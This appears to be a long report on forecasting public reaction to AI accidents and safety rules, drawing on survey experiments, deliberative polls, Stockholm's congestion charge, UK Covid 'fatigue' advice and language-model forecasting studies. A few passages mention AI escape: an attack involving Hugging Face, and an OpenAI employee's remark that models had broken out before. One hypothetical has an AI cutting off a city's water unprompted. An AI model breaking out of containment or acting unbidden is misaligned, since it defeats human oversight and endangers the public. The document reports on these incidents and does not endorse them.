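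The reply also assumes that people who believe in a danger will give it priority, which voters mostly haven't done. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues. Political leaders have advisers and more time to think about the danger. ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians suggest that argument can persuade some of them, though publicly backing a safety measure is much easier than passing one.

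One explanation for the voters' attitude is that beliefs of this kind change through vivid experience, which an abstract forecast doesn't provide. The difference between Japan and Britain after Fukushima fits this explanation. Some people who accept it think a detailed scenario or a film might be vivid enough, without a real disaster. In an experiment, short stories about individual victims raised concern about AI, though the researchers didn't test whether this led to political action.

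Near misses are unreliable as warnings because people can conclude either that they were lucky or that the system is safe. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of an invented space mission. Participants judged a manager whose mission had narrowly escaped failure much the same as one whose mission had succeeded. In later experiments on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that near misses made people more careful if the details showed how close the disaster had come.

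A company could say that the Hugging Face attack did limited damage and that engineers have fixed the flaw, while a campaigner could say that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid might have killed people. Repeated small incidents may favour the company's version, because each one that ends without serious harm makes the next seem more normal. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out before and that the company always tried to patch the problem.

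A deadlier accident wouldn't necessarily have a clearer cause. Suppose an AI system that controls equipment in several hospitals causes patients to die. Journalists might at first blame a power cut in one city and a faulty software update in another. By the time investigators found the common cause, many people would have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. People who already knew that AI systems could fail in this way would be more likely to recognise what had happened.

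Campaigners therefore have a reason to explain the risks and draft laws before an accident, whether or not they think an accident is necessary for change. Some politicians have begun linking the warnings to specific measures. After Hubinger's estimate made the news, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime, Common Dreams reports. If Birkland's two-year period is a good guide, nobody will be able to say until mid-2028 whether the Hugging Face attack helped produce such a law.

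## Do people's answers today predict how they will react later?

If a government waits until after an AI accident to poll people, it learns how they feel only when it already has to respond. Researchers can instead describe a hypothetical accident or law and ask people about it now. This is useful only if people react to the description roughly as they would to the real thing. The best tests of this come from outside AI, and their results are mixed.

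### How a scenario experiment works

In a scenario experiment, randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of a possible event and then give their views. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the cause of a serious AI accident would affect support for compulsory testing. An invented design might go like this:

1. The researcher recruits 3,000 adults, and a computer puts each of them in one of three groups of 1,000 at random.
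2. Two groups read a short news story, labelled as fictional, in which an AI system cuts off a city's water for two days and 12 people die. In one version, a criminal told the system to do it. In the other, the system did it without any instruction. The rest of the story is identical.
3. The third group reads a story of the same length about the same water system, with no accident.
4. Everyone then says whether independent testers should have to approve powerful AI models before companies release them.

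Suppose support is 60% among people who read about no accident, 63% among those who read about the criminal and 69% among those who read about the system acting alone. The six-point gap between the two accident stories has a margin of error of about 4.1 points, by the formula for comparing two polls, so the cause probably matters. The three-point gap between the criminal story and no accident could easily be due to chance.

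The researcher should work out the sample size beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support the researcher expects in the two groups. Detecting a difference between 63% and 69% takes about 970 people per group, so the design has 1,000. Detecting a difference between 60% and 63% would take about 4,100. Many small experiments that report "no effect" had too few people to detect one.

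The design isolates the effect of one detail, but participants spend only a minute on one story. After a real accident, some people would see weeks of coverage, hear politicians blame each other and talk to friends, while others would barely notice the news. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the real reaction. A researcher could get closer to it by adding versions of the story in which the company defends itself or the two parties take opposite sides, and by asking participants again a month later.

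### Asking people to predict their own reactions

A simpler approach is to ask people how they would react. For *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, published in September 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to imagine seven situations in which they found out afterwards that AI had been involved. In one, they imagined a painting they really liked and said whether learning that AI had made it would make them like it more or less, or would not change their views.

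| What people find out AI did | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Helped write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| Would decide whether they get a loan | 57% | 35% |
| Wrote a news article they found informative | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a promising medical treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Answered their customer service query | 41% | 53% |
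| Created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

The sample is good because Pew Research Center recruits its panel by randomly selecting home addresses. The ranking also makes sense, with more people objecting to AI in politics than in pop music. The share of people who would feel better was largest for medical treatment, at 13%. Among adults under 30, 66% said they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over.

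But the survey had no comparison group. Every respondent heard that AI was involved and then estimated how much this would change their view. To measure the actual change, a researcher would show everyone the same speech, tell a random half that AI had helped write it, and compare how much the two halves liked the candidate. The results could be quite different from 71%. Even people who did like the candidate less might still vote for them, as most Republicans who opposed a local data centre did.

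### When imagined choices match real votes

Swiss voters provide the best evidence that survey experiments can predict real choices. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including their age, education and country of origin, and then voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with the answers of 1,979 Swiss citizens in a 2014 survey.

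The researchers picked the citizens at random from the same municipalities. Each citizen judged applicants on ten screens, and a computer randomly varied seven of the applicants' characteristics. The researchers also randomly assigned each citizen to one of five survey designs, which showed either one or two applicants at a time and described them in either a paragraph (a vignette) or a table (as in a conjoint experiment). In one design, citizens had to choose between two applicants, while in the others they could accept or reject anyone.

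In the real referendums, an applicant's country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Hainmueller and colleagues calculated 21 effects of this kind and measured how far each survey design's estimates were from the real votes. The errors below are in percentage points.

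| Survey design | Average error | Largest error | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | – |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |

The best design reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, even though the survey and the votes were more than ten years apart and one might expect people to hide their prejudices from a researcher. The design that described one applicant in a single paragraph most resembled the real leaflet, but it missed the penalty almost completely. Comparing two applicants probably made people pay more attention, since fewer of them accepted everyone without much thought.

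The survey could show which applicants would do worse than others, but it was much less accurate at predicting how many would be rejected. Using the best design, the researchers predicted that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but voters had rejected 37%.

The same may be true of AI. If the invented water experiment found 69% support after one story and 63% after the other, the six-point gap would be a better guide to a real accident than either percentage. The Swiss results are also a reason for some caution about the seven-country conjoint experiment on AI rules, which used forced choices and online panels. In Switzerland, the forced-choice design still found the main pattern, but one of its estimates was off by 21 points. When the researchers repeated that design with students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose to 7 points and the largest to 28. A sample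 of keen chatbot users might similarly misrepresent how the general public would react to an AI accident.

The Swiss respondents also had the advantage of experience, which nobody has with a two-year pause on AI development. The analysis covered only people who said they had voted in such referendums, so they were imagining a choice they had already made in real life.

### Why people misjudge what they would do and feel

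Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do in a situation and what they do when it happens. It often arises because imagined choices have no consequences. For example, someone can tell a pollster that they would cancel their chatbot subscription after an AI accident without losing its help with their emails. As Hainmueller and colleagues note, surveys regularly overestimate how many people will vote, and the amount people say they would pay for something like a cleaner lake is a poor guide to what they would actually pay.

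People can also be wrong about how they would behave under pressure. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001) asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked sexually harassing questions. About two-thirds said they would refuse to answer at least one. When other women faced the same questions in what they believed was a real interview, all of them answered every question. The women who imagined the interview mostly expected to feel angry, but those who experienced it were more often afraid.

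Researchers don't yet have a reliable rule for when people will do what they say they would. Möller and Petzold note in their 2026 conference paper, *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, that studies comparing survey answers with real behaviour have had very mixed results. They propose that accuracy depends on social norms and on how much the behaviour demands of people. If they are right, a survey could predict fairly accurately who would sign a petition after an AI accident, but much less accurately who would stop using AI at work.

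People also tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect their feelings, which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the impact bias. In a 1998 study they published with colleagues, young academics expected to be much less happy for years if their university denied them a permanent job. But academics whose universities had turned them down in the previous five years were not significantly less happy than those who had got the job.

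Wilson and Gilbert give two main reasons. First, when people imagine an event, they focus on it and forget everything else that will be happening in their lives. In another of their studies, college football fans made more moderate predictions about how a game would affect them if they had first described what else they would be doing that day. Second, people underestimate how good they are at making sense of bad news and moving on.

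Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. People often predicted how they would feel about the event but later reported how they felt in general. When both questions were about the event, the predictions were more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this mismatch. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but people asked how worried they would be a year after an AI accident would probably overestimate their worry. American support for nuclear energy had returned to its earlier level a year after the Fukushima accident.

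A scenario experiment avoids part of this problem because participants read a story and give their current opinion, rather than predicting their future feelings. It can also include a small real action, like the petition in the British trial of AI messages.

### Washington's carbon tax lost twice

In 2016, Washington became the first US state to hold a popular vote on a carbon tax, which charges for the carbon dioxide released by burning fuels. The initiative, I-732, would have returned the money by cutting other taxes. It lost with 40.8% of the vote, according to the Kleinman Center (2019), an energy policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Two years later, supporters tried again with I-1631, which would have spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects. It also lost, with 43.4% of the vote.

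Surveys had suggested much wider support for a carbon tax. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) notes that most Americans told pollsters they favoured one, and estimates that the campaigns in Washington State cut support by 20 percentage points. High Country News reported that recent polls had pointed to a close result in 2018. Polls taken near the vote were therefore probably a better guide than general questions about carbon taxes, though still too optimistic.

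The drop had several likely causes: voters heard arguments from both sides, many people prefer to leave things as they are, and opponents spent heavily, as the Washington Research Council's *Based on Washington's experience, a carbon tax probably wouldn't pass by initiative* summarises. In 2018, oil companies paid for most of a campaign against the tax that cost about $31 million. In the published version of their paper, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) attribute some of the opposition to expected energy costs. They also found that ideology, as measured by votes on other initiatives, explained 90% of the variation between precincts (small voting districts). Many people who had sounded open to a carbon tax in a survey apparently voted on it much as they did on other initiatives.

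Changing how the state would use the money didn't solve the problem. Conservatives preferred the version that cut other taxes, and liberals preferred the one that spent the money on the environment. A campaign for an AI licence fee could face a similar choice between returning the money to the public and spending it on safety research.

The comparison with carbon taxes is useful for judging how large a lead in the polls is safe. A 20-point loss would reduce support for making companies test their models from 71% to 51%, and support for government testing from 59% to 39%. But it would be wrong to subtract 20 points from every AI poll, because a carbon tax raises the price of petrol and support for AI safety rules has so far depended less on ideology.

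Washington's legislature eventually passed a carbon price in 2021, in the form of a cap on emissions that requires large polluters to buy permits. In 2024, about 62% of voters rejected an initiative to repeal it. This doesn't prove that opinion had changed, because the policies differed and the carbon price now had the advantage of being the status quo.

### Stockholm changed its mind

Stockholm began charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre in January 2006. The charge was an unpopular idea, partly because the leader of the city's Social Democrats had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one. The Green party then made a trial its condition for supporting the national government. The trial lasted until the end of July, and a referendum followed in September. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) gives these figures for support.

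| When | Support for the charge |
|---|---|
| Spring 2004 and spring 2005 | 40% |
| Just before the trial | 36% |
| During the trial | 52% |
| City referendum, September 2006 | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge became permanent | 66% |
| May 2011, in most of Stockholm county | Over 70% |

The early polls asked how people would vote, and the 2011 poll covered a larger area, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. When the suburbs that chose to vote are included, a majority in the referendum opposed the charge, although those suburbs tended to be more hostile than the ones that didn't vote. Even so, support in the city rose by 16 points within months of the charge starting and kept growing.

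Börjesson and colleagues offer several explanations. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, so people could see that the charge worked. Some drivers found that it affected them less than they had feared. Once the charge existed, people may also have accepted it because they couldn't avoid it, and got used to the idea of paying for road space. The share of newspaper articles about the trial with a positive angle also rose, from 3% in the autumn before it to 42% the following spring.

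Living with the charge probably caused much of the change. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* compared Stockholm with two other cities and found that attitudes in Stockholm had been similar to those elsewhere before the charge. Afterwards, support was much higher in Stockholm, even after the researchers accounted for other influences.

People were bad at noticing that they had changed their minds. When Jonas Eliasson asked what had changed their opinion of the charge, more than half said nothing had, although earlier answers showed otherwise. This is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how an event would change their views.

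Experience with a policy doesn't always win it majority support. Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the next year. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a working paper published by the OECD, reports that support for charging rose in Stockholm and Gothenburg after the charges began, but fell slightly after officials revised the systems.

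Support for Stockholm's charge was at its lowest just before the charge began, which is also when politicians are most tempted to give up. Support for an AI safety measure could likewise fall before it starts and recover afterward, if the measure turns out to be less of a burden than people fear. Identity checks are a plausible example. Adults might object strongly to showing a chatbot company their passport, then find that it takes a minute and forget about it.

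Experience is less likely to raise support for a testing law, because its benefits are harder to see than emptier streets, and support for a long pause could fall over time. So knowing that people adapt isn't enough to predict whether they will come to like a measure. A government would learn more from a short trial followed by a vote, but this would work better for identity checks than for a pause whose main drawbacks appear after several years.

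### What people think after hearing the evidence

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change when they have time and help to think about an issue. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced information, and let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Then they repeat the survey. Stronger versions add a control group that answers both surveys but doesn't take part in the discussions. If only the participants' opinions change, the deliberation probably caused the change.

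The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) and Meta ran a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain, and 1,108 people in control groups. Among the 393 American participants, the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, a net change of about 18 people, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. Users and non-users of AI generally moved closer together on the policy questions, which suggests that some of their original disagreement came from unfamiliarity.

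A second poll with Meta, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of about 1,000. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants became more likely to agree that agents save companies time and help people be creative, and less likely to agree that agents which act on their own initiative are intrusive. But they also became less likely to agree that AI will reduce loneliness. They still wanted to give consent and to know what an agent was doing.

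In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents again, in a forum with six companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to doing so if the agent needed their approval before finalising an action. A poll that asked only whether people wanted AI to handle their money would have missed that condition.

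These polls had company partners and mostly asked how products should behave, so they are weak evidence of whether people would support a licensing law or a pause. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, came closest to a debate about legislation. It covered proposals in Colorado's AI law, which deals with systems that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and housing. The national group had 202 participants, and another 52 came from Colorado. With 52 people, the margin of error on a single result is about ±14 points, so only a very large majority would be good evidence of opinion in the state.

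A deliberative poll estimates what the public might think if everyone had the same information and time to discuss it, but most people will have neither. Before a real vote on an AI law, they would see advertisements written to alarm them and hear from politicians they already trust or dislike, and many would pay no attention. Washington's carbon tax campaigns also gave voters more information, but much of it came from campaigners trying to win votes.

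AI could narrow this gap a little. In one experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with language models, and their views tended to move in the same direction as the views of people who had discussed the same proposals in deliberative polls. But the researchers arranged those conversations, and people who don't care much about AI regulation are unlikely to start one on their own.

To forecast support for a testing law, a pollster could randomly assign people to three groups. The first would receive a balanced briefing and discuss the law, the second would see the advertisements that its opponents are likely to run, and the third would see advertisements from both sides. If support stayed above 60% in all three groups, legislators would have much better evidence than a single poll provides that it could survive a campaign. If support held up only after the balanced briefing, supporters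 would know that they had to reach voters before their opponents did.

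## Can experts or language models predict public reactions?

In an emergency, governments rarely have time for a survey experiment, so they rely on their advisers' judgement. British officials did this in March 2020 when deciding how soon to ask people to stay at home because of Covid-19. Two senior advisers warned in public that people would tire of restrictions that started too early.

### The British forecast of "fatigue"

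At a press conference on 9 March, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, said that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigued". Three days later, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said that people told to stay at home too soon would get fed up just when staying there mattered most. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) records both statements.

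This argument for waiting depended on two claims, that people would follow the rules less as time went on and that this decline would do more harm than the infections an earlier start would prevent. The second claim could easily be false even if the first was true.

The evidence for even the first claim was weak. SAGE, the group of scientists advising the government, discussed it on 13 March. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records some evidence, though not strong, that people find quarantine harder the longer it lasts, and no comparable evidence on social distancing. The group added that this difficulty was no reason to delay measures that the spread of the disease called for. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence.

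Harvey, who signed the letter, later reviewed the research and found too little evidence to justify a policy. In Hong Kong, surveys during the 2009 flu pandemic showed that people gradually stopped keeping their distance. But they also became less worried about infection, so they may have relaxed because they felt safer. In Canada, some people quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak stayed at home even after their release date.

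The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the government's "nudge unit", says the evidence at the time pointed to high compliance. It cites an early review of quarantine studies and records from American cities in 1918 and 1919, where compliance began to weaken only in later lockdowns. The team has a reason to stress this, because some journalists had traced the idea that people would tire of restrictions to its head, David Halpern.

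In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), Whitty said the phrase was probably his most prominent communications error and had definitely not come from behavioural scientists.

### What people did

Most people in Britain kept following the COVID-19 rules. *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines* (Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt, 2022) analysed repeated answers from 50,851 adults between April 2020 and February 2021. Participants rated how closely they were following official recommendations, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). About 33% reported high compliance throughout. Another 53% became less compliant over the summer but returned to roughly their earlier level in the second wave. About 15% dropped sharply and didn't fully recover, though they were still at about 5 out of 7 in February 2021.

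These figures probably overstate how well the public complied. Participants were volunteers who rated their own behaviour, and those who complied more were more likely to stay in the study. The rules also changed, so following them took less effort in August 2020 than in April.

Some people did grow weary, though, and *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, which used surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, found that those who felt more fatigued reported following health advice less. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* reported a British survey in which support for restrictions weakened during the first year, but people on average still backed every measure. A Dutch study, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, found that support mostly rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic,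 while behaviour was steadier. Officials who watched only opinion polls could therefore have overestimated how much behaviour would change.

People in Britain kept up restrictions for months, so locking down a week earlier seems unlikely to have exhausted them, though this evidence doesn't show exactly what would have happened.

### Did the forecast delay the lockdown?

The government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the official inquiry concluded that a week's delay led to 23,000 more deaths in England in the first wave. It also found that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

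Accounts differ on how much of the delay came from the fatigue forecast. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the inquiry that Whitty and Vallance had repeatedly warned him about fatigue, and Harvey considers the forecast at least partly responsible. Whitty accepted that he should never have linked fatigue to the first lockdown, but said fatigue was irrelevant to the actual discussions about timing. Harvey also suggests that ministers who opposed a lockdown for other reasons may have used fatigue as an excuse.

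The delay also had other causes. SAGE's members had data that were five to seven days old, so the epidemic was further along than they thought. Whitty said that many people in Downing Street didn't grasp how fast exponential growth would turn small numbers into large ones. Officials also had good reasons not to close schools and businesses before they had to. The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths caused by the whole delay, and nobody can say what share of them the forecast caused.

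In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the inquiry's chair Hallett (2025) blamed a fragmented system with several behavioural teams for a lack of accountability over advice such as "behavioural fatigue". Nobody said what share of people would stop complying or by when, so nobody could check the forecast as the weeks passed.

An adviser who says the public would tire of a pause on AI development within a year is making the same kind of forecast. The forecast may be right, but a government shouldn't reject a pause because of it without asking how many people would turn against the pause, by when, and how the adviser knows.

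### How well social scientists predict

Specialists don't necessarily forecast better than a simple rule. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023) describes two tournaments that the Forecasting Collaborative ran on American social trends, including political polarisation, life satisfaction, support for the parties, racial and gender bias, and the mood of social media posts. Teams of social scientists received past data and made monthly forecasts for the next year. In the first tournament, which began in May 2020, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts with newer data.

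On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as assuming that the latest figure would stay the same or return to the past average. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate when they had studied the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

A narrower test on moral opinions had a similar result. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* used a theory about which side of an issue has the more persuasive moral arguments. Its forecasts for 60 survey questions beat a basic benchmark, with a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the benchmark. But forecasts that only extended past trends were just as accurate.

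Experts seem to do much better when they predict the results of experiments. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. They randomly assigned workers different incentives, such as a higher rate of pay, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then described the experiment to 208 academic experts, told them the results for three incentives, and asked them to predict effort under the other 15.

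The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly in line. The average was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts because their errors partly cancelled out. Well-cited professors did no better than other academics. Experts beat students and online workers at predicting the amount of effort, but not at ranking the incentives from best to worst.

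Expertise helped more in a later study of a large behavioural experiment. According to *Can large language models help predict results*, the average correlation between a person's forecasts and the actual effects was 0.61 for researchers and 0.38 for volunteers from a university pool.

Differences between these tasks explain much of the contrast. DellaVigna and Pope's experts knew exactly what each group of workers would experience, and randomisation kept everything else equal. The Forecasting Collaborative's teams had to predict both what would happen in the world and how people would react to it, in a year that included a pandemic and a presidential election. Forecasting whether support for AI regulation will be higher next autumn is like the second task. Experts are more likely to be right about which of two accident stories will raise support more, because that is like the first task.

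People who correctly predict the direction of an effect may still misjudge its size. In *Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics*, volunteers recruited through social media and psychology websites predicted two effects of political bias in research. They got both directions right, but predicted effects of 0.41 and 0.45 standard deviations when the actual effects were 0.21 and 0.33.

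### How simulated respondents work

A language model can produce a forecast in minutes. One method is to use simulated respondents, meaning answers from a model that has been told to reply as particular kinds of people would. For the invented experiment about an AI system cutting off a city's water, it would work like this:

1. The researcher takes the age, sex, education, region and party of 1,000 real survey participants.
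2. For each participant, the model receives a short description, such as a 58-year-old Republican woman in Ohio who didn't go to college.
3. The model reads one of the stories and answers the question about compulsory testing as that person might.
4. The researcher repeats this with the other stories and compares the average answers.

Running the model 100,000 times instead of 1,000 would make the margin of error tiny, but if the model is wrong about how Republican women in Ohio see AI, the extra runs would repeat the mistake.

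This method is best at reproducing opinions that pollsters have already measured, partly because the model may have been trained on those polls. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play Americans of different backgrounds and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a major election survey. But the ratings varied less than real people's, and their relationships with people's characteristics often differed from those in the survey. The results also changed when the researchers altered the instructions slightly or repeated them three months later.

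The missing variety could be a serious problem for AI policy. A simulation might correctly estimate that 71% of people support a testing law and still miss a minority angry enough to organise against it. The #keep4o protesters were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and a model simulating the typical user would probably not have predicted their protest.

### Predicting the results of new experiments

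A model that describes current opinion badly might still predict what would change it. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and more than 105,000 participants. They used GPT-4 to simulate the participants' answers. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and at 0.90 in unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

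Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size wrong. If a model predicts effects of 4, 8 and 12 points when the real ones are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is twice the real effect. A campaign could still use those predictions to choose between three messages, because the order is right, but they could badly mislead a government that needed to know whether support would stay above 50%.

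Simulated answers can also look realistic without responding to new information as people do. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this criticism. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research that found blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms. Blind spots about norms could matter a great deal when predicting, for example, whether people will think it shameful to use AI at work after an accident.

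Training a model on real answers reduces some of these problems. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model hadn't seen, its predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before this training. It also outperformed GPT-4o by 13%.

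In the strongest recent test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), models forecast results directly instead of simulating people. Vivalt gave the models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, then compared the forecasts with results published after each model's training data ended. The models had no internet access. The table covers 862 results from 21 papers published from May 2026 onwards. Errors are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's outcomes vary.

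| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect at all | 0.040 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 SD of the published result. On a yes-or-no question with 60% support, one SD is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 49 percentage points, so 0.053 SD would be about 2.6 points. The average error was higher, at 0.098 SD, or about 4.8 points on the same question, because the forecasts for a few papers were much further off than the rest. A forecast with an error that size could miss most of the six-point gap between the two water stories.

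The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their 80% prediction ranges contained the actual result about 80% of the time, and the ranges were wider for results that were harder to predict.

This is impressive, but the studies were mostly randomised trials of economic programmes. Vivalt also found that forecasts were better when study plans were longer. People forecasting the reaction to an AI accident won't have a detailed description of who will hear about it, which politicians will comment and what else will be in the news.

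### Events the model has never seen

Neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Vivalt tested whether a model can predict how the public will react to a new event. The experiments were new to the models, but the researchers supplied the text or the plan. To forecast the reaction to a real accident, a model must also predict how the media and politicians will present it. Vivalt cites encouraging evidence that AI now beats humans at forecasting geopolitical events, but forecasting an election or a ceasefire differs from forecasting how worried people will be afterwards.

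Researchers could test this using the events of 2026. GPT-5.5's training data reportedly ends in December 2025, when 7% of Americans put AI among their top five issues in Navigator Research's poll. A researcher could give the model that figure and the news coverage of the Hugging Face attack, then ask it to predict the August figure, which turned out to be 11%. The researcher could then add coverage of the September warnings and ask for the October figure, which turned out to be 21%.

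The researcher would have to choose the articles by a fixed rule, such as the ten most-read news stories each week, because someone who already knows that the warnings drew attention might pick articles that reveal the answer. Two correct forecasts could also be luck, so a convincing test would need dozens of events, including some that the public ignored.

Until someone runs such a test, a model's forecast of the public reaction to an unprecedented AI event deserves less trust than its forecast of an experiment's results. The forecast of public reaction may still be better than an official's intuition about fatigue, because a researcher can check how well the same model predicted reactions to past events.

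### How to score a forecast

Forecasters can only build a track record by answering questions that later events settle. "Will the public support a slowdown?" is too vague to settle. In September 2026, 77% of Americans in a Quinnipiac University Poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. A better question is "Will at least 80% want AI companies to slow down or stop when Quinnipiac next asks the same question, if it publishes the result by 30 June 2027?" This question counts both answers because support for slowing down alone could fall if people switched to wanting a complete stop.

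The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast that the share reaches 80% | Score if it does | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 30% and says so, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 10% to sound more certain, it worsens to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25.

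Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* uses this version, which runs from 0 to 2. A score of 0.3 is good on that scale but poor on the 0-to-1 scale.

A forecaster's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. If Quinnipiac interviews about 1,000 people each time and opinion doesn't change, the published figure has roughly a 5% to 10% probability of reaching 80% by chance alone. If the share stayed below 80%, a rule that forecast 8% on that basis would score about 0.006, far better than the 0.09 for a forecaster who said 30%. One question isn't enough to tell who has more skill, because the forecaster would have scored better if the share had reached 80%. But a forecaster who can't beat the rule over 50 questions isn't adding anything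 to it.

Officials could have turned Whitty's warning into a question of this kind, such as whether the share of adults who said they were following the rules would fall by ten percentage points within six weeks of a lockdown. Advisers who put the chance at 80% and those who put it at 10% could then have compared their records before the second lockdown.

### Forecasting the reaction to an AI accident

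Suppose a government wants to know how Americans would react if an AI system caused an accident that killed at least ten people. It could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Choose a measure and two dates.** The question could be what share of people will put AI among their top five issues in Navigator Research's first poll after the accident, and again six months later. The second date matters because alarm can fade. A separate question should cover behaviour, such as how many people stop using AI at work.
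2. **Start with no change, then look at past cases.** The latest share is 21%. Its jump around the September warnings and the drops in support for nuclear power after reactor accidents suggest that a large rise is possible.
3. **Run a scenario experiment.** The versions could vary who died and whether the company hid earlier problems. As with the Swiss citizenship votes, the differences between versions deserve more trust than the levels.
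4. **Ask several language models.** Each should forecast the result directly and also simulate respondents. A researcher should first check both methods on events after the model's training data ended. If they disagree widely, the final range should be wider.
5. **Collect independent human forecasts.** Pollsters, psychologists, people who know the industry and people from both parties should each write down a number before seeing anyone else's. They can then discuss their reasons and agree on a forecast. In the study that used the 0-to-2 scale, agreed forecasts had smaller errors than individual ones.
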